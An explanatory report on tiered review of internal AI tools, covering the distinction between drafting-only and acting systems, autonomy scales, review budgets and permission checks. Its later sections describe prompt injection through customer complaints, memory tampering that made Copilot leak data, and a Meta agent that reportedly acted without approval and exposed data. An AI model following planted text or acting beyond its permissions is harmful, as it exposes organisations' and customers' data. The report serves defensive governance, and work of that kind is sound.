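# Proportionate review of internal AI tools: whether systems that only draft or check need the same process as systems that act

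## What an internal AI review is, and what "assistive-only" means

An internal AI review is the assessment and approval that many organisations require before an internal AI tool goes into use, and again when the tool or its use changes. Internal AI tools are AI systems that an organisation's own staff use or that run inside its own processes, whether it built or bought them. Examples include a chatbot that summarises contracts for the legal department and a program that pays suppliers' invoices. The chatbot only produces text for a person to read, while the payment program moves money, and an organisation has to decide whether both should go through the same review.

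### How a review runs

The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes how the governing body of the US central bank reviews its own uses of AI. (OMB, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets AI rules for federal agencies.) Staff who use AI in their work submit a written description of the use to a central AI team, which enters it in an inventory, checks whether the Board's AI policy permits it, and screens it for signs of high risk. If the team confirms that a use is "high-impact", a category OMB defines, the use goes through an impact assessment and the chief AI officer must explicitly approve it. The assessment covers the data, the purpose, possible harm to rights, safety or privacy, and the plans for security and testing. After approval, software monitors how staff use AI on the Board's systems and can shut off a use that breaks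 the rules.

A review can only cover tools that someone has listed in the inventory. Whoever keeps the inventory must also decide how small a tool can be and still need its own entry. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify common off-the-shelf uses together, because listing each one would be impracticable, but it does not let agencies leave them out.

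The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) covers the questions and tests in more detail. Its form has questions about what problem the AI is meant to solve, whether something other than AI could solve it, and who might be affected. An officer then rates eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy and security. If every rating is low, the officer can recommend ending the assessment there. Otherwise, the team completes the full form, narrows the tool until the ratings are low, or drops the idea. The full form has questions on data, fairness, testing and how people can challenge a decision. For testing, the agency suggests acceptance criteria, which are specific, verifiable conditions that a tool must meet to show that a particular harm is under control. A criterion for a tool that checks invoices might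 state how many of a hundred planted errors the tool has to catch.

Approval usually comes with conditions of use. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore. The firm has an AI application that drafts sections of internal reports, and staff must treat the output as a first draft and check it for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

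PwC also shows who takes part in a review. The owner of the use case is accountable for whether the application serves a real need and has proper oversight. A technology risk team advises on access rights and controls. The developers build and monitor the application, and the specialists who use the drafts approve them. The Australian form has similar roles, with an assessing officer who fills it in, an accountable owner, and an approving officer with the authority to accept the ratings. Some organisations add a board above these roles. At OPM, the US government's personnel office, the director chairs the board, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the general counsel and the senior privacy official are members. The board must meet at least quarterly, so a tool that needs its approval could wait three months, which is a long time for one that only edits prose.

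Reviewers generally assess risk before counting safeguards (inherent risk) and again after counting them (residual risk). The Digital Transformation Agency measures inherent risk with "existing baseline or standard controls" already in place, excluding only new ones, so a reviewer has to decide what belongs to the baseline. If an employee reads every AI-written letter before it goes out as part of normal office practice, the inherent risk looks low from the start. If the organisation added this check because of the tool, the inherent risk is higher, and someone should have to show that the check works.

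The distinction matters because some organisations attach duties to inherent risk and others to residual risk. Australian federal policy requires a governance body for any use with high inherent risk, however good its safeguards are. The Western Australian Government sends a project to its AI advisory board when the residual risk is mid-range or higher. A tool with high inherent risk and excellent safeguards would therefore go before a governance body under the federal policy, but might not go before the Western Australian board, at least on risk grounds.

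### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to other programs through software called scaffolding. Engineers also call these programs "tools", but the term "software tools" avoids confusion with the AI tool as a whole.

The developer gives the model a list of the software tools it can call and the format for calling them. When the model's output contains a call, such as a request to look up an order number, the scaffolding runs the look-up and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another call or a final answer. The model only produces text, and the scaffolding affects the outside world by executing some of that text as commands. What an agent can do therefore depends on which commands the scaffolding will execute.

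*Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts software tools by whether they help a model perceive (a database, an internet search), reason (a calculator, a scratchpad) or act (a calendar, a website, a phone call). It also sorts agents by permission, from read-only through constrained writing to full writing. A system that looks up company documents before answering a question is read-only. So is a "deep research" agent that searches the open web and writes a report, although it takes in far less trustworthy material.

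### Action-space and autonomy

IMDA separates two properties that everyday talk about "agentic" AI tends to run together. Action-space is the range of things a system can do, which depends on its software tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the system decides its own steps, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA illustrates the two with four versions of a software engineering agent:

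| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |
| **Less autonomy** | Sees directory listings but needs approval to read a specific file; cannot write to files or reach the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, but only with human approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |

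A single scale would misclassify the top-left and bottom-right boxes. The agent in the top left can read every file unsupervised but cannot change any of them. The one in the bottom right can do serious damage, but only if a person or the procedure allows it.

The distinction between what a system can do and how independently it acts also applies to physical machines. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025), written for the World Economic Forum, uses "authority" for what IMDA calls action-space, and gives the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of low authority and medium autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and contrasts it with an agent that has many software tools but stops to ask its user for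 feedback.

Feng and colleagues also provide the most useful scale for autonomy. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice that developers make. To show this they keep the model, the software tools and the task the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the role of the user:

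1. **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work. The agent helps on request, for instance by summarising a report that the user has open.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent share a plan and work in parallel, and the user can take over any part of the agent's work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads the planning and the work. The user gives feedback and preferences but may have no way to take control directly.
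4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires sign-off.
5. **Observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

IMDA cites this scale and uses a four-step version that leaves out the consultant level. Neither version measures risk directly. Feng and colleagues point out that if a level 4 agent can do something dangerous after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that does the same thing without approval.

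### A strict definition

People call many kinds of products "assistive", "copilots" or "decision support". In the strict sense, an assistive-only tool produces drafts, summaries, flags or advice and has no technical means of changing data, sending messages or making transactions. An acting system can change data, send messages or make transactions, with or without human approval. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws a similar line. It covers systems capable of "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and sets aside chatbots and document look-up systems that are not set up to act autonomously.

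The words "no technical means" matter because a developer can instruct a model never to send email and still leave the email function connected. Even with that instruction, the tool is an acting system. IMDA prefers access controls that stop an agent from calling a software tool at all. In its advice on the open-source agent OpenClaw, it warns that safeguards written into the prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten".

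Human approval does not make a tool assistive-only. One tool might send its draft when an employee clicks "approve", while another requires the employee to copy the draft into an email and send it. The two feel nearly the same to the employee, but the first is connected to the email system and would send email by itself if an administrator switched off the approval step.

An "agentic" system can still be assistive-only. Bank of Singapore has one that reads tax filings, property documents and dividend statements and drafts a memo on where a client's wealth came from. People validate the memo, and the system makes no credit, onboarding or risk decisions, so it is assistive-only provided that it cannot write to the bank's client records. The definition covers only what a tool can do, not how risky it is, and this system handles some of the most sensitive papers a client owns.

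### Three tools at one company

Take an invented online retailer with a customer service department and a finance team. It has three AI tools waiting for review.

Tool A drafts replies to customer complaints. When an employee opens a complaint and asks for a draft, Tool A reads the complaint and the customer's order history, then shows a reply in a side window. The employee edits the reply, copies it into the email system and sends it. Tool A has no connection to the email system.

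Tool B runs unsupervised every night, checking the day's expense claims and receipts against company policy. In the morning, the finance team gets a list of the claims it flagged, with reasons. Tool B cannot write to the expense system. Finance staff look into the flagged claims and approve the rest in batches.

Tool C handles refund requests. It can issue refunds up to $200 and update customer records without anyone's approval, and it passes larger requests to an employee. Staff can read a log of what it did.

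| | What it can change | Action-space | Autonomy | Nearest user role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Nothing | Smaller | Less | Operator |
| Tool B | Nothing | Smaller | More | Observer |
| Tool C | Refunds up to $200, customer records | Larger | More | Approver |

Tools A and B are both assistive-only, but Tool B checks hundreds of claims without human involvement. If the retailer required an employee to approve each of Tool C's refunds, Tool C would have much less autonomy, but it would have the same action-space and still be an acting system.

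### The disagreement

One side holds that a tool that cannot act cannot do much harm. Somebody has to read Tool A's draft and send it, and if the draft is bad, they lose a minute and discard it. IMDA's list of risk factors gives this view some support. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, and IMDA expects a mistake to do more harm when an agent executes financial transactions than when it summarises internal meetings. Review also takes time that reviewers could spend on more dangerous systems. The Federal Reserve Board is developing a framework that matches approval authority to risk, so that people lower down the organisation can approve more uses.

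The other side answers that advice can cause harm when people act on it. A wrong answer about a warranty harms a customer just as much when a human sends it. The Australian policy reflects this worry. It covers any use of AI that will materially influence administrative decisions affecting people, whether or not the AI can act on its own. This side also doubts that human reviewers will reliably catch errors, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

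Both sides can cite an incident at Meta in March 2026. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from another employee. According to Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, the agent took action without approval, and sensitive company and user data was exposed to employees not authorised to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled and, as Futurism reported, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". An engineer had acted on the answer without doing other checks.

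The unapproved action seems to have been the reply itself. If so, the agent was not strictly assistive-only, and the incident is a poor test of tools that cannot act. But the damage came from the advice, and a tool that could not post could have produced the same advice. The engineer who ran it would have seen the answer first, and might or might not have caught the mistake.

The two sides mainly disagree about how effective that person is as a safeguard. Tool C can't issue a refund of more than $200, although the cap doesn't limit how many refunds it issues. Tool A's drafts have no cap, so if one promises a free replacement for a $3,000 order, the only safeguard is an employee who reads the whole draft before sending it.

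## Whether to use one review process or several

The retailer could put all three of its tools through the same review, or give Tools A and B a shorter one because neither can change anything. With three requests, the choice matters little. If a full review takes 40 hours of reviewers' time, the retailer needs 120 hours and can examine everything properly. Giving every tool a full review becomes difficult when there are many more of them. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026) describes companies whose AI systems have multiplied from a handful to hundreds.

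### The case for one process

If assistive tools get a shorter review, sponsors and vendors have a reason to call their tools assistive, which they wouldn't have under a single process. An organisation with several levels of review can reduce this incentive by having reviewers assign the level from facts, such as which systems the tool can write to. But the sponsor supplies most of those facts and can leave one out, deliberately or not.

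The facts a review relies on can also go out of date. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. Some of them described vendors switching on AI features in software the organisation already used, with no new assessment. Even a long initial review would have missed those features, because they arrived later.

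A single process also keeps the inventory complete, since a tool that skips review can easily be left off. The organisation needs that inventory when someone finds a security flaw in a model and it has to work out which tools use that model. This is a reason to register every tool, but registration takes minutes, so it doesn't justify a 40-hour review for each one.

With a single review process, staff have only one procedure to learn, and they may find it fairer. Janke (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, reports a survey that the software company PagerDuty commissioned in April 2026. Of the 1,250 office professionals surveyed, all outside IT and at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, 81% believed that their employer applied its AI rules differently to leaders. That complaint is about a person's rank, though, and levels of review based on what a tool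 does would treat a director's chatbot and a clerk's chatbot alike, provided that nobody makes exceptions for the director.

The last argument for a single process is that tools can cause harm in combination. Suppose Tool A drafts a reply that wrongly promises a refund, and an employee sends it. The customer quotes the promise in a refund request, and Tool C, which reads such requests, pays out. Separate reviewers could miss this risk because Tool A looks like a drafting aid and Tool C has a $200 cap. A single process makes it more likely that the same people review both, but a team that spends 40 hours on each tool separately can still miss the connection. Someone has to compare the entries in the inventory to find which tools feed each other, and that task is the same however many levels of review there are.

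### The case for several levels

Reviewers have a fixed number of hours, so time spent on a meeting summariser leaves less for a payment agent. Mills and colleagues argue that low-risk requests take attention away from serious ones, and that several departments often review the same submission and reach different conclusions. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI governance, and they offer no measurements. However, the reasoning doesn't depend on their authority or data. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes* similarly warns that teams without a structured approach may over-govern minor systems or miss hidden risks in important ones.

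Some evidence suggests that minor tools do get heavy review. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) draws on a study of government AI rules in ten countries and interviews with about 20 officials, regulators, vendors and experts. One senior official complained that even the simplest, safest uses were being governed "to within an inch of their lives". An Australian agency had counted 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or slightly different information. About 20 interviews are too few to show how common heavy review of minor tools is. The 71 points are also evidence of duplication, which an organisation could remove by making its teams share answers, without introducing levels of review.

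Defenders of a single process answer the bottleneck argument by pointing out that nobody knows a tool is low-risk until someone has reviewed it. Mills and colleagues, for example, would give little or no review to an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send, but would give their deepest review to one that drafts credit memos for small-business loans. Both tools only draft, so a hurried reviewer who sorted them by what they produce would put them in the same group.

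### Evidence from software changes

Software engineers have a similar dispute about changes to running systems. At many companies, a change advisory board from outside the team that wrote a change must approve it before release. DORA, a research programme that Google acquired in 2018, has tested whether such boards help.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers or managers, about how their organisations release software. It sorted them into four performance groups by how often their teams release, how long a change takes to reach users, how long they take to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to fall in the lowest group if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes.

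Part of that result is close to automatic, because two of the four measures concern speed and waiting for a board takes time. The result on failures is more informative. DORA found no evidence that formal approval went with a lower failure rate. Its data also supported a possible explanation of how approval could increase failures: slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier.

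Earlier DORA research had similar results. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, which found no correlation between outside approval and the failure rate, and concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process. The book also includes a comparison directly relevant to levels of review. According to a set of online study notes, *Chapter 7*, outside approval of every change was associated with worse performance, while approval of only high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, did better. These notes are second-hand, so the comparison still needs to be checked against the book.

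All of this evidence comes from surveys, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so bad releases may be as much a cause of approval boards as a result of them.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed data on more than a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019, along with questionnaires and workshops. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms the board had not rejected a single change, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). A high approval rate could mean that boards approve changes without scrutiny, or that teams prepare carefully because they know a board will review their work. The FCA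 suggested that boards acted more like "flight control", coordinating changes without really checking them.

Two other results from the same review complicate the case against process. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents, although they may simply be better run. Major changes were also twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so the classes did help somewhat to predict risk. But if, for illustration, one change in ten were major, standard changes would still cause more than four-fifths of the incidents, and an organisation that stopped looking at them would miss most of the changes that cause incidents.

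This evidence may apply only partly to AI tools. DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review inside the team, backed by automated tests. That suits code because colleagues can read it, tests can often find faults within minutes, and the team can often roll it back. The customer service department that wants Tool A probably has nobody who can examine the model, and a wrong sentence in a reply to a customer triggers no automatic alert. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that having an approval step is enough to prevent failures, but it does not show that a four-hour review of a drafting tool works as well as a 40-hour one.

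DORA's guidance *Streamlining change approval* supports having different levels of review. It lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need it. It also offers some support for a single procedure, since people with a clear change process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top performance group in the 2019 survey. DORA calls a process clear when people know the steps from submission to acceptance for each type of change they usually make, so the steps can still differ between types.

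### Whether delay drives unapproved use

If review is slow, staff may also stop waiting for it. Unapproved AI use, often called shadow AI, is common, but estimates vary widely. A Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, reported in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, found that up to a third used AI without oversight from IT. In the PagerDuty survey, 66% had used AI at work although they believed company policy did not permit it. Dynamic Business reports an early 2026 Gartner survey of 12,004 people in 40 countries, in which 88% of employees with company AI also used personal AI tools for work. The surveys asked about different things, so someone who uses a personal tool with the employer's permission would count in Gartner's figure but not in PagerDuty's.

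These totals don't show that slow review is the cause, and the reasons people give are more useful evidence. In ManageEngine's *The Shadow AI Surge*, 30% of the professionals who gave reasons for skipping approval said the process was too slow or unclear. More of them said they were using their own device (42%), the tool seemed low-risk (36%), or they hadn't known they needed approval (34%). In a Ricoh survey, 53% of workers blamed the extra work and friction that approved tools create, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026). Faster review would not help these workers unless it also got better tools approved.

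The theory that slow approval drives people to unapproved AI also fits poorly with who uses it. Senior people can presumably get a request approved faster than anyone else, but Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* describes a survey by the IT firm TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of the staff below them.

The 36% who thought their tool was low-risk had, in effect, classified it themselves. An organisation that chooses not to set formal levels may therefore end up with informal ones that staff apply without telling anyone.

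Strict rules do not seem to prevent this. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global survey, asked employees who use AI about conduct such as breaking AI policies or uploading company information to public tools. Such conduct was most common where employers banned generative AI (67%), less common where a policy guided its use (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). The comparison makes the last group look better than it is, since employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, and some employers may have banned AI because staff were already misusing it. But the survey does not support the idea that a ban keeps people from using AI.

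The Australian interviews give the most detail on how delay affects staff's use of AI tools. Of the 27 organisations, 26 had found unapproved use. Managers described staff who had started using public chatbots before any approved tool existed, and some organisations tolerated this until they could provide one. Budget and regulatory cycles of four or five years lengthened the wait. Approved tools reduced the risk, but unapproved use continued alongside them. The one organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked public tools early. Managers elsewhere doubted that blocking could work for long, because staff can use the same chatbots on their phones without their employer seeing.

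The choice between one review process and several depends most on what staff use AI for. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff mainly used unapproved AI to draft, summarise and look things up, with some coding. No manager reported an unapproved agent, though managers may not know about every agent that an engineer builds. Still, the tools people adopt without permission are largely the ones that a tiered process would approve fastest. These tools can expose sensitive data. Staff at the organisations studied had uploaded engineering drawings and commercially confidential material to public chatbots, and 34% of respondents to PagerDuty's survey had put customer data into public AI tools. If a drafting tool waits months for approval, some staff will meanwhile paste customer data into tools that nobody has reviewed.

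None of these surveys compares organisations that review quickly with those that review slowly, so the size of the effect is unknown. Most of the sponsors also sell workplace technology. The evidence supports the modest claim that delay is one of several causes of unapproved use. Some of BCG's interviewees mentioned unapproved use, but the larger theme was that teams abandoned worthwhile projects because the approval process looked too hard.

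### A hundred requests and 2,000 hours

In an invented example, an organisation gets 100 requests a year and has 2,000 hours of reviewers' time.

| Process | Hours needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same review for all, 40 hours each | 4,000 | 50 requests reviewed, 50 still waiting |
| Same review for all, 20 hours each | 2,000 | All reviewed, none in much depth |
| 70 light reviews (4 hours), 20 full (40 hours), 10 deep (80 hours) | 1,880 | All reviewed |
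| The same, with a 2-hour spot-check on half of the light group | 1,950 | All reviewed, 50 hours left |

If reviewers use the 40-hour process and take requests in the order they arrive, about five of the ten most serious requests will still be waiting at the end of the year. Reviewers could take the serious ones first, but they would then have to sort requests by risk before reviewing them, which a uniform process was meant to avoid. The 20-hour process clears the queue but gives the ten most serious requests only a quarter of the time they need.

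The figures for three levels assume that every request is in the right group. If some of the 70 requests given a light review should have had a full one, spot-checking half the group will find half of the misplaced requests on average, provided the checker recognises every mistake. Each one found needs another 36 hours.

| Wrongly classed as light | Found by spot-checks | Total hours | Missed and in use |
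|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,986 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2,058 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 2,130 | 5 |

The budget has room for two wrongly classed requests but not six. If even one of them needed a deep review, finding it would use 76 hours, more than the whole reserve. An organisation that plans for three levels should therefore hold back more than 50 hours, or it will have a reason not to look too hard for its own mistakes. Requests classed too low are also less likely to be reported, because a sponsor whose risky tool gets a four-hour review probably won't complain, while one whose harmless tool lands in the 40-hour group will.

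A process with levels lets some risky tools into use after too little review, while the uniform 40-hour process keeps them out as long as teams wait for approval. In the case with six wrongly classed requests, three risky tools get only a light review under the process with levels. In the same case, 36 of the 100 requests deserve at least a full review, and under the uniform process about 18 of them are still waiting at the end of the year. If one in six of those teams goes ahead without permission, the uniform process also ends up with three risky tools in use. Those three have had no review and appear in no inventory, whereas the three that got the light review have had four hours each and are listed. If every team waits, the uniform process is safer on this count, but it leaves 50 teams without a tool.

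The choice depends on the number of requests and the hours available to review them. With 50 requests or fewer, 2,000 hours is enough to review each one fully, and a small organisation can reasonably choose to do that. Using several levels of review becomes worthwhile only when there are more requests than reviewers can fully review, and only if the requests are sorted well.

### One intake, different depth

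Both sides can have most of what they want if everyone fills in the same short form and the answers determine how much review follows. The Federal Reserve Board and the Australian Digital Transformation Agency already work roughly this way, with a common first step that ends early for low-risk uses.

In Mills and colleagues' version, each question on the form corresponds to a particular risk. Software routes the request according to how much damage a failure would do, whether the organisation has handled a similar use before, and whether it already has safeguards that work. They suggest that at least 75% of requests could go ahead under standard precautions, up to 20% could get a quick check against earlier cases, and 5% to 15% would need a thorough review. A fourth route is for uses the organisation prohibits. These percentages and the 70–20–10 split in the example above are guesses, so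 an organisation should count its own requests before relying on either. AI Forum New Zealand suggests starting with a simple screening matrix and using past cases as examples, so that different teams sort similar tools the same way.

A common intake form addresses several of the arguments for a uniform process. Submitting the form adds a tool to the inventory, so small tools are not left out. Staff have only one submission process to learn. Sponsors describe their tools but do not choose the level of review. A single inventory also lets a reviewer look for combinations, such as Tool A's promise and Tool C's refund, but someone must be assigned to do this.

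The remaining question is how far to trust the form. In the fastest route that Mills and colleagues describe, the team goes ahead without waiting for approval, so the form is the entire review and a wrong answer takes effect the same day. In the example, a person spends four hours per request comparing the answers with the tool itself. This check seems worth keeping even for the most ordinary drafting tool, because it takes only 280 hours for all 70 requests, or 14% of the budget, and the rest of the system depends on the sorting.

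Choosing the right questions for the review form matters as much as checking the answers. If the form covered only whether a tool can act, the credit-memo assistant would go through the same review as the meeting summariser. The form must also cover what people will use the output for and what data the tool reads. Whether the tool can act still belongs near the top, and the reviewer should check this rather than accept the sponsor's statement that the tool "only drafts".

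## Checking that a tool really cannot act

On the retailer's intake form, the customer service department described Tool A as a drafting aid with no connection to email. The department may believe this without having checked the tool's settings, so the reviewer has to check them. This would probably take most of a four-hour review.

A reviewer has to examine each tool as the company has set it up, because two tools built on the same model can do completely different things. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the software tools it can call, and the environment it runs in, including the files and systems it can reach. For example, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude reaches different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

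### The permission inventory

The reviewer starts by listing every software tool and connector (a ready-made link to another system, such as a mailbox or a document store). The list should come from the administrator's settings page, not the vendor's product description, and include disabled connectors that staff could switch on. Anthropic, for instance, lets users choose which software tools to enable and set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Unless an administrator applies the same settings to everyone, one employee's copy could be assistive-only while a colleague's can send calendar invitations.

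Some software tools are too general to list by name alone. A computer-use agent operates a computer by clicking and typing, so, as IMDA points out, it can do anything a person could do with that computer and its browser. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from an inventory entry that reads "browser", so the reviewer has to list the sites and accounts the browser can reach.

Next, the reviewer records whether each entry's permission is read or write. It helps to list creating, changing, deleting and sending separately, because a permission called "mailbox access" may cover all four. An action that needs a person's approval still counts as a write permission. The reviewer also removes any access the tool doesn't need, following the principle of least privilege. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation.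 The principle applies to read access too. Tool A, for example, needs to see orders only from the customer whose complaint is open.

The reviewer also has to find out whose credentials the tool uses, because the account it logs in with determines what other systems will let it do. According to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the agent OpenClaw by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, so it can open any file that user can open. If an IT administrator installs it, it could have access to nearly everything. IMDA recommends giving an agent its own account with minimal access and making a person or department accountable for it.

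If all staff query a tool through one separate account with wide access, the tool may show junior employees information they couldn't open directly. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested for this at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company with an internal agent that answers questions about the business. Knovel checked seven user accounts against four business domains, or 28 combinations. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered the conversation towards data those accounts weren't allowed to see, for example by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account that covered only property. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts.

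Then the reviewer traces every data egress path, which is any route by which information can leave the system. Email and file uploads are easy to spot. Less obvious paths include web searches, because the search terms can contain customer data, and links or images that the application loads from an outside server when it displays an answer. By default, according to IMDA, Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to fetch something from the web, just as it does to edit a file.

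The model may be a route for data to leave the organisation if another company hosts it. OpenClaw can send a user's messages, files and emails to an outside model provider in normal use, and IMDA warns that users may not realise this. The transfer belongs in the inventory even if a contract with the provider makes it acceptable. IMDA recommends routing all outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that controls which outside services the agent can contact.

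The reviewer should give memory a separate entry that records what the tool keeps between sessions, where it keeps it and who can delete it. Stored data can build up over months, and text that an outsider plants in memory can influence later sessions, even after a restart. The security firm Varonis found a set of flaws that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data, partly through tampering with its memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft had patched them by the time of the report in August 2026. A drafting tool that keeps nothing after the employee closes the window avoids these memory risks.

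The last entry is who or what uses the output. If another program reads Tool B's list and rejects the flagged claims, the two programs together can act, even though Tool B has no write permission. The reviewer therefore has to follow the output until it reaches a person or a system that changes something.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction such as "never send email" only makes the model less likely to produce a command to send. If the tool has no permission to send, the command fails, whatever led the model to produce it.

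Prompt injection can lead a model to produce such a command. An outsider places text in material the system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. Tool A is exposed to this because it reads complaints, which anyone can write. The developer's instruction and the outsider's both reach the model as text, so the model has to determine which to follow, whereas the email server only has to check whether the account may send.

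IMDA generally favours deterministic limits, such as access controls, which work the same way every time. It adds that instructions in prompts tend to differ from user to user, whereas an organisation can set and enforce a system-level limit for everyone. It still accepts softer safeguards for problems like harmful content, which takes too many forms for fixed rules to catch and which another model may catch better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA suggests adding monitoring or human review. But a rule such as "this account may not send email" is easy to write, so there is little reason to leave it to a prompt.

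Access controls fail if the tool can change them. IMDA recommends keeping the off-switch, the rules on outgoing traffic and the logs in a separate layer that the agent can't modify. If a tool has administrator rights over its own settings, a reviewer should treat it as having every permission it could grant itself.

### What a tool could do and what it may do

Organisations often keep a capable system in an advisory role. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, could do this with two separate scales:

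| Level | Capability: what the system could do | Allowed autonomy: what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Perform a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Help people make decisions | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use software tools to complete a defined task | Act under supervision, with approval, reversible steps or other safeguards |
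| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Act without approval of each step, within limits set beforehand |
| 5 | Run whole operations and adapt | Make and carry out decisions under delegated authority |

A system's capability determines the highest possible level, and the organisation then chooses an allowed level based on the risk, whether actions can be undone, and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the system needs a redesign.

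One ExxonMobil system helps oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It has level 3 capability, but the company allows it to run only at level 2 because its answers are hard to verify independently and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. A second system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has level 4 capability but runs at level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could also run it at level 2, with people carrying out the repairs it recommends, and move it between the two levels without reassessing its capability.

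The company could move the repair system to level 2 by removing its permission to start repair jobs, or by leaving the permission in place and telling it only to make recommendations. Only the first change would make it assistive-only, so a reviewer can't tell from the level alone whether the system can still act. An inventory should therefore record what a tool's current permissions let it do separately from what the organisation allows. If the two differ, the reviewer should have the extra permissions removed or treat the tool as an acting system.

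The reviewer also has to judge the capability of the system as a whole. In the data-repair system, each component agent has level 3 capability, but together they find a gap, diagnose its cause and start the repair, so Zheng and colleagues place the whole system at level 4. Their two examples show that a company can apply the scales to real systems, but not whether doing so reduces accidents.

### Trying forbidden actions

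An inventory records what the settings are supposed to allow. In its OpenClaw case study, IMDA warns that a policy such as cutting off network access may not take effect because of underlying settings. IMDA recommends "deliberate negative tests", in which a tester asks the agent to do realistic work involving applications it shouldn't reach or files it shouldn't read or change, and checks that the agent can't get round the restriction.

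For Tool A, a tester would set up a copy with invented customers, so that any forbidden action that succeeds does not affect real ones. The tester would then ask the copy to send the reply, issue a refund, change a delivery address, open another customer's order and fetch an outside web page. The tester should also put a harmless instruction inside a test complaint to see whether the tool follows it. In a trial that Google ran with Singapore government agencies, a computer-use agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses when instructed to.

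The tool's reply is poor evidence of what it did or can do. A model can produce "I have sent the email" when nothing was sent, or "I can't send emails" because of an instruction, even though the tool still has permission to send them. The tester should check the logs of the email and order systems, then use the tool's credentials to try the same actions without the model. If the vendor won't share the credentials, the retailer can at least check which permissions its own email system has granted to the vendor's application.

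Testing the permission directly also saves time. A model's output varies, so a tester has to repeat each request many times. If a model breaks an instruction once in 50 attempts, a tester who tries 20 times still has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure. But the email server should return the same result every time unless someone changes the settings.

IMDA advises setting pass and fail criteria before deployment. A simple criterion for an assistive-only tool is that it fails if any attempt to change a record, send a message or make a transaction succeeds.

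### How read-only tools leak data

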